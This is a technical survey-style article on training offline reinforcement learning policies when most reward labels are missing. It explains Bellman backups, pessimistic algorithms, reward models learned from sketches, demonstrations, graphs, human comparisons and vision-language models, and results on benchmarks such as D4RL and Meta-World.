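# Training offline reinforcement learning policies on predicted rewards

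## Offline reinforcement learning when most rewards are missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn a good way of acting from a fixed record of past behaviour, produced by a robot, a person or another program. Standard methods need a reward for every recorded step. In many records only a small part of the steps has one, so whoever runs the training must either discard the rest or fill in the missing rewards.

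### States, rewards and the Bellman backup

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s (for a robot arm, the joint angles and the position of a cup). The learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, a single number. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on s and a. One recorded step, consisting of s, a, r (if known) and s′, is called a transition.

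A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many offline methods reach the policy by way of Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Anyone who knew the Q-values of the best policy could act well by picking the action with the highest one. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that come after it, and learning algorithms turn it into an update, the Bellman backup:

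new Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Suppose that in one recorded step, a gripper hovering over a cup closes and grasps it, for a reward of 0. The current estimates in the holding state are 10 for lifting and 2 for letting go. With γ = 0.9, the backup sets the value of closing to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The previous step, in which the gripper moved over to the cup, then gets a value of 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

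The reward label enters the calculation only as the term r, and no other term corrects it if it is wrong. If the label is missing and someone fills in a 1, closing is worth 10 and the approach 9. An error of 1 in the label becomes an error of 1 in the value at that step, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 the step before that. If every label is too high by 1, the errors add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. In a task that never ends, this uniform error does no harm because it raises the value of every action equally, but errors cause problems when only some of the labels are wrong.

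### Why a fixed record is hard to learn from

The other term in the backup, the maximum over next actions, causes errors even when every reward is correct. Suppose the arm could also throw the cup but never does so in the recorded data. Because the Q-function is normally a neural network, it still outputs a value for throwing, say 30. The backup takes the largest value, so closing the gripper is now worth 27 and approaching the cup is worth 24.3.

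A learner that could act in the world would soon throw a cup, see it break, and lower its estimate of the value of throwing it. An offline learner can't make that correction, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Training makes the problem worse by pushing the policy towards actions with high Q-values, including those whose values are wrongly high. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the established name for this problem, extrapolation error.

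A rarely seen action can also look better than it is by luck. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows this in the bandit, a problem with a single state and no future. Suppose the record contains action A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B once, when it happened to give a reward of 1. A learner that goes by averages picks B. The paper calls this spurious correlation and distinguishes it from intrinsic uncertainty, a loss that arises because the record holds too little of what the best policy would do and that no algorithm can remove.

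Levine and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning is hard because the learned policy must act differently from the behaviour policy (the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the record) to do better than it. The learner therefore has to answer "what if" questions that the record does not settle. Even knowing the optimal actions in the recorded states is not enough. If a policy copies those actions and errs at a rate ε on states like the recorded ones, the best possible guarantee on its mistakes over a run of H steps grows as H²ε, up to a constant. If the learner can instead visit new states and be told the optimal actions there, the bound grows as Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring constants. They differ because a single mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where the 1% error rate no longer holds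 and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run.

### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low values to poorly covered actions or staying close to the behaviour policy. Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a good policy would visit. In the bandit example, subtracting a penalty of one over the square root of the count from each average lowers A to about 0.57 and B to 0, so the learner picks A.

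In their pessimistic value iteration algorithm, Jin and colleagues subtract such a penalty at every backup and make it large enough to exceed the likely estimation error. They prove that this eliminates the loss from spurious correlation and that the remaining loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that pushes down the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. With enough weight on that term, the estimated value of the policy stays below its true value with high probability.

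Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC changes little in the existing algorithm TD3 besides the policy update. The policy maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's action, a is the recorded action and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises any difference between the policy's action and the recorded one.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses only the values of recorded actions. IQL replaces the maximum in the backup with an expectile, an average over recorded actions that gives extra weight to high values. It then imitates the recorded actions, favouring those whose values exceed this average.

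All four algorithms take the reward r as given. Their pessimism protects against errors from sparse data, but not against wrong reward labels. Suppose a reward model (a function trained with some supervision to output a reward for any state or transition) overrates closing the gripper, and the dataset contains that action 10,000 times. The algorithm treats the action as well covered and applies almost no penalty. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also makes the point that overestimated rewards undermine the pessimism of the algorithm that trains on them.

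### Where the gaps come from

States and actions are often easy to log, but somebody has to judge the reward. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot learning to cut an onion. Its owners may have recordings of some attempts at the task, which a person steered by remote control and then scored by hand. They may also have many more recordings of other tasks, such as picking up an onion or cutting a carrot. These show how the arm and the knife behave, but nobody has scored them for onion cutting.

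In medicine, Levine and colleagues imagine learning from real patients' treatment histories, with symptoms and test results as the observations and physicians' choices as the actions. These histories may not contain rewards. Someone with clinical judgement would first have to decide how to weigh a lower fever against a new side effect, and then score each patient's history.

Some records lack actions instead of rewards. A video of a person cooking, for example, shows what happened but not the motor commands behind it. Recovering missing actions is a separate problem, and methods for filling in rewards generally assume that every transition already has its action.

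### A labelled set and a larger unlabelled one

Hu and colleagues define the problem using two datasets. The labelled set D₀ contains N₀ transitions with true rewards, meaning rewards that come from the task itself or from the annotator whose judgement defines the task. The unlabelled set D₁ contains N₁ transitions without rewards, and N₁ is typically much larger than N₀. Both sets come from the same dynamics, though different behaviour policies may have produced them, and the learner may use both.

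A learned policy is evaluated by its suboptimality, which is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the learned policy, both under the true rewards. Filled-in rewards are used only for training, so a policy that collects a lot of predicted reward but little true reward has failed. Reward bias is the performance lost by training on rewards that differ from the true ones.

D₁ is similar in form to the data for imitation learning, which Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes as states and actions without rewards. However, imitation learning copies an expert, and D₁ need not come from one.

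An unlabelled transition can still teach a learner where an action leads. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) describe a property they call stitching. If one recorded path runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner can join them into a route from A to C. Suppose only the path from B to C has labels, with a reward at C. The learner can then use the unlabelled path to reach that reward from A, which does not appear in the labelled data.

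Unlabelled data cannot show which states are worth reaching. If other unlabelled steps run from B to D, and no labelled step touches D or anything resembling it, the data give no reason to prefer one destination to the other. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for problems in which rewards and dynamics are linear in a known set of features. In these problems, uncertainty about the reward depends only on the size and quality of the labelled set. Unlimited unlabelled data would remove all uncertainty about the dynamics but would not reduce uncertainty about the reward. Because the theorem assumes the features are known, it does not cover a network that learns its features from the unlabelled data and might then need fewer labels.

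Even for learning the dynamics, a dataset's coverage matters as well as its size. Hu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient for each dataset. In a problem with a small number of states and actions, each state-action pair that the best policy visits has a ratio, which is the pair's share of the data divided by its share of the best policy's time. The coefficient is the lowest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is at most 0.1. Their performance bound multiplies the number of transitions by the coefficient, so a million transitions with a coefficient of 0.01 are equivalent in the bound to 10,000 with a coefficient of 1.

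A Bellman backup needs a numerical reward r, so transitions without one must be relabelled before they can be used. Relabelling means writing a new reward into recorded transitions while leaving the states and actions unchanged. The new reward may be a reward model's prediction, the lowest possible reward (zero filling, which Yu and colleagues call UDS), or a prediction minus a multiple of the model's uncertainty (penalised prediction, which Hu and colleagues call PDS).

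### Test suites and scores

Most experiments on the question run in simulation. D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020, pairs recorded datasets with simulators in which researchers can run the finished policy and measure its true return. Three of its tasks ask a simulated body to move forward: hopper has one leg, walker2d has two, and halfcheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Each task comes with several datasets that differ in behaviour policy:

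- "random" comes from an untrained policy;
- "medium" holds a million steps from a policy whose training stopped partway;
- "medium-replay" holds everything the learner recorded on its way to that level;
- "medium-expert" mixes expert data with weaker data in equal amounts.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal in a maze. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, so the true reward for nearly every transition is 0. In the "play" and "diverse" datasets, the recorded robot was mostly walking somewhere else, so the learner has to combine parts of different trajectories to find a path to the goal.

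These datasets include all their rewards, so experiments on missing rewards have to hide most of them. This makes the test artificial, but it allows a comparison run with the true reward for every transition. This run is the true-reward reference, which many papers call the "oracle".

Meta-World is a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a library of shared datasets, hosts 50 Meta-World datasets produced by scripted experts. Hu and colleagues use the suite as a multi-task test, in which data recorded for one task can serve as unlabelled data for another.

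Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Scores are undiscounted returns rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. A policy can score above 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists random and expert returns of −20.27 and 3,234.3 for hopper, and −280.18 and 12,135 for halfcheetah. An average return of 1,800 is a score of 55.9 on hopper but 16.8 on halfcheetah. For AntMaze, the reference returns are 0 and 1, and the score is the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

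Scores from different versions of a benchmark suite are not always comparable. Younis and colleagues say that D4RL is still the default benchmark but depends on software that nobody maintains. They have regenerated many of its datasets and added new locomotion datasets with stronger experts. Their walker2d expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 on their version represents a better policy.

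Their baseline runs, which used all the true rewards, also show that a high score on some datasets is weak evidence that the reward labels were good. On the new "medium" hopper data, behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions and doesn't use rewards, scored 94.5. Three methods that do use rewards scored about the same, with TD3+BC at 94.5, CQL at 94.0 and IQL at 94.7.

On the regenerated "play" data for the large AntMaze, the choice of offline algorithm affects the score more than most other factors. CQL scored 20.7, IQL 29.0, TD3+BC 32.7 and AWAC 86.7. Two ways of filling in rewards are therefore comparable only under the same algorithm. These scores are also somewhat inflated, because each averages the best checkpoints from three training runs. Finding the best checkpoint requires a simulator, and Fujimoto and Gu found that an offline policy's performance can vary considerably from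 one late checkpoint to the next.

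## Training a reward model from annotated episodes and demonstrations

Unlike benchmark datasets, recordings of a real robot usually have no rewards, so a person has to supply some before a reward model can predict the rest. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) describe the whole procedure, which they built for a robot arm at DeepMind.

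### From a sketched curve to a policy

The arm worked over a basket that held a red, a green and a blue object. One task was to lift the green object, and another was to stack it on the red one. One archive stored every run, whether a person, an earlier policy or a script controlled the arm. The script, called the random watcher, moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. For these objects, the archive held about 37,900 episodes (recorded runs of up to 20 seconds), or 193 hours.

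A new task went through six steps:

1. A person steered the arm through the task to record demonstrations.
2. Annotators watched a small share of the archive and sketched a curve of progress over each video.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learned from the sketches to score single frames.
4. The reward model relabelled the whole archive, including episodes recorded for other tasks.
5. An offline algorithm trained a policy on the relabelled archive.
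6. The team ran the policy on the robot, added the new recordings to the archive and, if the policy misbehaved, went back to step 2.

To sketch an episode, the annotator moves a cursor through the video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the arm is to finishing. A green band at the top is only for frames in which the task is done. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Annotators sketched demonstrations and also episodes from other tasks, which gave the reward model examples of low progress too.

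Sketching suits tasks where a person can tell which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues note that it would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same poses in a cycle, or for tasks where speed matters.

### Why the model ranks frames

Annotators agreed about which frames in an episode were better but not about the overall scale, so the team did not use regression, which would train the reward model to output the sketched number. Suppose one annotator draws a grasp at 0.2 and a lift at 0.5, while another draws them at 0.5 and 0.8. Regression would then have the same target, 0.5, for a lift in one video and a grasp in the other, even though the lift is 0.3 above the grasp in both videos.

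The model therefore trains on pairs of frames from the same episode. Write s for the sketched value of a frame and r for the model's output. Whenever the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another, this loss applies:

ranking loss = max(0, r(lower frame) − r(higher frame) + 0.1)

This is a hinge loss. It is zero when the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher than the worse one, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. If the model outputs 0.40 for the better frame and 0.35 for the worse one, the order is right but the gap is 0.05 too small, so the loss is 0.05.

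A second hinge loss separates finished from unfinished frames:

- if s is above 0.85, success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r)
- if s is below 0.85, success loss = max(0, r − 0.7)

The total loss is the ranking loss plus 10 times the success loss. A finished frame that the model scores at 0.8 adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the total, far more than a typical ranking error. The success loss compares frame scores with fixed numbers, but the green band gives the top of the scale the same meaning for all annotators. Lower on the scale, the losses determine the order of frames but not their exact spacing, even though a Bellman backup adds up the actual values.

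### What the relabelled archive was worth

Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting and 1,201 for stacking, about 2% and 3% of the archive. The policy came from a variant of D4PG, which trains a Q-function (the critic) and a policy trained to choose the actions with the highest predicted value. The distributional critic predicted the spread of possible returns as well as their average. The algorithm did not include the pessimism usual in offline reinforcement learning.

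Most of the archive had little to do with any one task, so the team drew 25% of each training batch from data for the target task and 75% from the archive as a whole.

Operators then tested each policy from ten starting positions in each of three conditions. The "hard" condition had more varied objects in more varied places, and the "unseen" condition had green objects that never appeared in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

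| Training run | Lift, normal | Lift, hard | Lift, unseen | Stack, normal | Stack, hard | Stack, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| No random-watcher data | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Target task's episodes only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary critic | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With so few trials, a gap of 10 points means little, but the collapse in the third row is far too large to be chance. Cabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the archive. The archive had about 8,500 lifting episodes and 10,300 stacking episodes, so a shortage of recordings doesn't explain it. Better labels don't either, because all the runs that varied the data used the same reward model. The diversity explanation fits with extrapolation error, because an algorithm without pessimism has to learn from the data which actions are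 bad.

A human operator judged success at the end of each run, but nobody could supply a correct reward for all 7 million steps, so the experiment had no policy trained on true rewards for comparison. The success rates therefore show that the procedure works, but not how much the errors in the predicted rewards reduced performance.

### Delusions

Early policies often learned unwanted behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Cabi and colleagues call these errors "delusions" and trace them to sketches that covered too few states. Annotators first sketched rewards for randomly chosen demonstrations, but a policy trained to maximise the predicted rewards can reach states unlike any the annotators had seen.

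The fix was to sketch some of the episodes in which the delusion appeared, retrain the reward model, relabel the archive and train a new policy. Each task typically needed two or three rounds of this, and the totals of 894 and 1,201 sketches include the sketches from these rounds. In the stacking task, the first round's policy picked up the green block and dropped it. The second tried to place it on the red block, and the third succeeded.

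Each training run was offline, but someone had to run the policy on the robot and watch it to find and repair the delusions. A team with only a fixed dataset could not have found them this way.

### Demonstrations as the only labels

Sketching about a thousand episodes for every task takes a lot of work. Demonstrations already contain some information about reward, since the person who recorded them was doing the task. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) used demonstrations as its only supervision. Its method, offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), trains a classifier to tell demonstration frames from frames in unlabelled recordings. The classifier's output R(s), between 0 and 1, is the predicted reward. The loss is −log R(s) for a demonstration frame and −log(1 − R(s)) for an unlabelled frame, so training pushes R(s)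 towards 1 on demonstration frames and towards 0 on unlabelled ones.

Unlabelled recordings can contain good behaviour, but the loss pushes all their scores towards 0. In the simulated arm tasks the team used, each successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, so about 15 other successful episodes stayed in the unlabelled set for every demonstration. A large network can fully minimise this loss by memorising the demonstration frames and scoring everything else 0.

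The correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods for training a classifier without any confirmed negative examples. With a set of known failures, and with η as the share of successes in the data, the right loss would be:

η × average of −log R over successes + (1 − η) × average of −log(1 − R) over failures

Nobody has labelled the failures. But the unlabelled data are a mixture of successes and failures, so an average over the unlabelled data equals η times the average over successes plus (1 − η) times the average over failures. Rearranging gives the missing term:

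(1 − η) × failure average = unlabelled average − η × success average

If the demonstrations resemble the successes hidden in the unlabelled data, they can stand in for the successes, and every term is now computable.

Suppose an object resting in its slot appears in 10% of demonstration frames and 5% of unlabelled frames. Without the correction, the best score for such a frame is 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. With η = 0.5, the weight pulling the score towards 1 is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the weight pulling it towards 0 is 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. The best score is now 1, as it should be if only successful episodes reach that state.

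However, someone has to choose η. The team used 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the arm episodes were successful. Too high a value can make the second weight negative, which raises scores more than the data justify. This version of ORIL still did best overall.

To discourage memorising, the classifier also trains on randomly altered images and uses only half of the unlabelled episodes, while the policy uses all of them.

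ORIL learns its policy with critic-regularised regression (CRR), which trains a critic on the predicted rewards and imitates only the recorded actions that the critic rates above the policy's own choice. The table shows average returns on two of the four arm tasks, each with 8,000 episodes in total. There were 189 demonstrations for sliding and 298 for stacking a banana.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
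|---|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest, no classifier | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True-reward reference | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows what a classifier that had memorised its training data would produce, which on the sliding task was far worse than copying the demonstrations. The correction helped on both tasks, but on sliding ORIL reached only 69% of the return of the true-reward reference, so Żołna and colleagues are generous in describing the two as close.

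ORIL beat both forms of cloning on five of nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement problems. Most of the nine tasks had fewer than ten demonstrations. A further test on four of them doubled the dataset by adding episodes from poor policies. The classifier filters out much of this bad data, but not all of it. On a walking task, ORIL's return barely changed, from 829 to 836, while the return from cloning all the episodes fell from 396 to 248. On a humanoid running task, ORIL's return fell by 27%.

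### Saying when the task was solved

A demonstration shows that an episode succeeded but not at which step. ORIL's loss treats every frame of a demonstration as a success, including those in which the arm has barely moved. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) studies two ways to add the missing timing information on similar arm tasks, where the true reward is 1 if the task is solved and 0 otherwise.

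Their time-guided reward needs no extra annotation. Demonstration frames get a target of 0 before some time t₀ and 1 after it, while unlabelled frames get 0. The classifier is then refined in rounds. The data are split into two halves, a separate classifier trains on each half, and each classifier supplies new targets for the other half. This makes an error that a classifier has memorised less likely to return to it as a training target.

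In the other approach, a person marks every frame of a few demonstrations as solved or not. A reward model trained on those frames alone was unreliable, and policies trained on its rewards sometimes did no better than behavioural cloning. Adding the unlabelled frames with a target reward of 0 brought the policies close to the reference trained on true rewards. Many of those zeros are wrong, but the unlabelled frames presumably help because they include failures and odd states that the demonstrations never contain. The zeros serve only to train the reward model, which can still give a good unlabelled frame a high reward when it relabels the data.

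The time-guided version used 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, and the frame-by-frame version used 16 to 47. Policies cloned from the demonstrations scored only a third to two thirds as high as policies trained on the true reward. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame annotation is unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but can close the gap with 20 to 50. Once training included the unlabelled data, using eight times as many annotated episodes made little difference.

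Annotation took more work than these counts suggest, because the team annotated a further 59 to 101 episodes per task as a validation set for choosing among reward models with different settings. In the frame-by-frame version, the total was around 100 episodes per task, most of them used for validation. The published curves show the best of the policies trained with reward models selected using three validation measures, and identifying the best policy requires a simulator.

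A reward model's validation score only roughly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. Very high scores reliably went with good policies, but some reward models with low scores also produced good policies. Results also depended on the offline algorithm. CRR did well with a learned reward in all four tasks, whereas D4PG failed completely with the same reward, despite reasonable results in two tasks with true rewards. A D4PG variant had worked for Cabi and colleagues, but they had trained their reward model on about a thousand sketched episodes and repaired it over several rounds.

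### Spreading rewards over a graph

*Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that similar states and actions earn similar rewards. Its method needs neither demonstrations nor a yes-or-no reward. Each recorded state-action pair is a node in a graph. The weight between two nodes depends on how far apart they are in each part of the state and action, such as joint angles or speed, and the method learns how much each part matters by predicting known rewards from one another. Each unknown reward then becomes the weighted average of all the other rewards, known and unknown. Repeating this step converges to R_U = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL R_L, where R_L holds the known rewards, R_U holds the inferred ones, I is the identity matrix, W_UU holds the weights between unlabelled nodes, and W_UL holds the weights from unlabelled nodes to labelled ones. With true rewards for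 10% to 20% of the data, the method beat time-guided rewards and zero filling on all but five of more than 40 Meta-World tasks. In drawer opening, its return was 4,466, against 2,890 for time-guided rewards and 1,895 for zero filling. The test favoured the method because the known rewards were scattered at random, which usually leaves a labelled step close by in the same episode. An annotator who labels whole episodes would leave much larger gaps. A graph of 40,000 pairs took nearly 20 gigabytes of memory, so the team cut datasets of a million pairs into slices.

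### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently moved to longer tasks, such as folding clothes, and have changed what annotators mark. Scoring progress by elapsed time takes less work than sketching. A frame 40% of the way through a successful video gets a score of 0.4. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that these scores were inconsistent for T-shirts. A fully flattened shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening had taken.

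Their annotators instead mark where each subtask starts and ends, and the progress scale, which Cabi's annotators could not agree on, is calculated from these marks. Each subtask's share of the scale is its average share of the time across all videos, and progress rises evenly within each subtask. If flattening takes 40% of the time on average and folding takes the rest, halfway through flattening is 0.2 and halfway through folding is 0.7 in every video.

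*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the judgement further. Annotators only say whether a short stretch of video shows progress towards the goal, movement away from it or neither. A model trained on these labels then labels the remaining video and adds up the results into a progress curve, which can fall when the robot makes a mistake. In a study with five annotators, each labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking subtasks.

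Unlike the 2019 system, both teams also skip the Bellman backup and train the policy by weighted cloning, which gives a recorded action more weight if the predicted progress rises after it. An error in the reward model then changes how strongly the policy copies one short stretch of behaviour but does not spread to the values of earlier steps. However, an action gets no credit for what it makes possible much later.

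Chen and colleagues report 83% success in folding a flattened T-shirt and 67% starting from a crumpled one, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning. On towel folding, Mao and colleagues report 99.4%, compared with 78.5% for SARM's method and 62.1% for plain cloning. Their new labels with SARM's weighting rule gave 92.3%, so about two thirds of the improvement over SARM came from the labels and the reward model trained on them, though this comparison covers only one task.

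Other projects try to avoid building a new reward model for each task. *SARM2* (2026) describes one reward model that recognises 22 general types of action, and *RARM* (2026) measures progress against a single reference demonstration. Some reward models are also pretrained on a much larger scale, such as the one in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which used 35 million samples.

A progress score can stay high after the robot drops an object near the end of a task, because the scene may still look nearly finished. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores movement. Its model learns from successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change over the next half second, and the reward depends on whether the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. Like ORIL, it needs no labelled failures, but it never treats unlabelled data as failures, so it doesn't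 need ORIL's correction.

They tested it on a real robot with four tasks and 100 recorded episodes for each, half of them demonstrations and half runs of a cloned policy. They used the reward model to label every transition, then trained a critic similar to the one in IQL on the labelled data. The final policies succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials, against 28% with the best rival reward model, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% for the cloned policy. The lead over cloning is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 200 trials per method, the 6.5-point lead over the best rival reward model could easily be.

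## Reward labels from human comparisons and pretrained models

Anyone who can tell which of two recordings went better can provide reward information, without having to sketch a reward curve or perform the task. An annotator watches two short clips and picks the better one, and a reward model trained on many such choices predicts a reward for every recorded step. More recently, researchers have used pretrained vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text, to do the choosing or scoring.

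### From a choice to a reward for each step

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use it as follows. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The probability that the annotator picks B is

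P(B) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

and training minimises

loss = −log P(the clip that the annotator picked)

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for clip A, a total of 1.0, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for clip B, a total of 2.0. The predicted probability that the annotator picks B is then P(B) = e²/(e¹ + e²) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks B and 1.31 if the annotator picks A.

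When the labeler chooses B, training pushes the output up for all three steps of B and down for all three steps of A, with equal force. One comparison therefore can't show which moment decided the choice, but that information builds up over many comparisons. If both clips show a gripper approaching a cup but only B shows the grasp, the pushes on the approach frames roughly cancel, while the grasp frames are only pushed up.

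### What comparisons leave undetermined

If two clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change the formula's result, so comparing them doesn't determine the offset of the rewards.

Human comparisons fix the scale of the predicted rewards only loosely. In the preference model, a reward gap of 1 between two clips means that the annotator picks the better one 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. But if the annotator always picks the same clip, no finite gap fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. The final scale therefore depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large outputs.

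Comparisons also don't determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps. Rewards of 0, 0 and 2 for clip B would give the same P(B) as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, but different Q-values. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum from the first step is 1.62 for the first set and 1.78 for the second.

Much of this is harmless if one reward model labels the whole record. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, although it can change what an algorithm learns. IQL, for example, weights recorded actions by an exponential of their estimated advantage, so larger rewards put relatively more weight on the actions with the highest estimates. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if runs never end or all have the same length. But if a run ends on success, an extra reward of 1 per step gives a policy that delays finishing up to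 10 in total discounted reward when γ = 0.9, which may be more than the reward for finishing.

The main problem arises when predicted rewards are combined with true ones, because the two can be on different scales. Suppose the labelled steps have a true reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the reward model's outputs for the unlabelled steps range from 3 to 5. A dropped cup in the unlabelled data then gets a higher reward (3) than a finished task in the labelled data (1), even if the reward model ranked all the unlabelled frames correctly.

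Standardising the outputs only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues, who built Dream2Reward, subtract the mean of a reward model's outputs over a task's dataset and divide by their standard deviation before training the critic. This puts different reward models on a common scale. However, a standardised output of 0 is the average for that dataset, whereas a true reward of 0 may mean failure.

### Choosing comparisons from a fixed record

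Earlier preference methods generally ran a policy, on a robot or in a simulator, to produce clips for people to compare. Shin and colleagues take the clips from the existing dataset, so neither the reward model nor the policy needs new experience. They train the reward model on people's choices, relabel every transition with its predicted reward, and run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

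To get the most from each question, they train several reward models from different random starting points and look for pairs of clips on which the models disagree. If a fraction p of the models ranks clip A above clip B, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. They also tried information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward after an answer. The two measures can differ. If half the models give A a 99% chance of being preferred and half give it 1%, an answer would yield about 0.92 bits of information. If every model gives A a chance close to 50%, the models may still split evenly on which clip to rank higher, but an answer would yield almost no information.

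In the main experiments, a program acted as the annotator and always picked the clip with the higher true return. Before testing their method, Shin and colleagues gave every transition the same reward to check whether the D4RL tasks needed a good reward. The table shows some of the results on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of the same algorithm trained with true rewards. In the two Maze2D tasks, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but in the recorded data the ball rolled to random places.

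| Dataset | Same reward everywhere | Learned from random comparisons | Learned from comparisons with high disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, small | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Maze2D, medium | −16 | 72 | 86 |
| Halfcheetah, random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |

On the medium hopper data, a constant reward did better than either learned reward. When every reward is the same, the algorithm (advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted cloning) imitates the recorded behavior, which was enough to score well on this dataset. Reported without this comparison, the learned reward's score of 94 would make the reward model look good.

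The strongest evidence comes from the mazes, where a constant reward was nearly useless or worse, and 10 to 15 comparisons recovered most of the performance that a million true rewards gave. The score of 114 on the random halfcheetah data is weak evidence, because even the policy trained on true rewards had a return of only 11, compared with more than 12,000 for D4RL's expert, so none of these policies learned to run.

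Asking about the pairs with the most disagreement worked better than asking about random pairs on four of the five tasks that Shin and colleagues selected as sensitive to the reward. On the fifth, a traffic simulation, random pairs scored higher, 110 to 89. Each result comes from three training runs, so the ranking of the question-picking methods is tentative.

Comparisons can also define a task that the data were not recorded for. A policy learned from data of a cart and pole moving at random spun the pole anticlockwise for 190 of 200 steps on average, compared with 72 in the data. In a small study, six people taught the ball to reach the goal in the medium maze, and the best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 with true rewards. All six also taught the ball to circle an open maze, although no recorded clip contained a full circle.

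### A vision-language model picks the better image

Even if a method needs only 15 answers from a person, it needs new ones for every task. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang et al., 2024) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which receives two images from the dataset and a sentence describing the goal. The model responds to a first prompt by comparing the images in writing, and to a second by using that text to choose the first image, the second image or no clear difference. The method discards pairs with no clear difference, trains a reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss, relabels the whole dataset and runs IQL.

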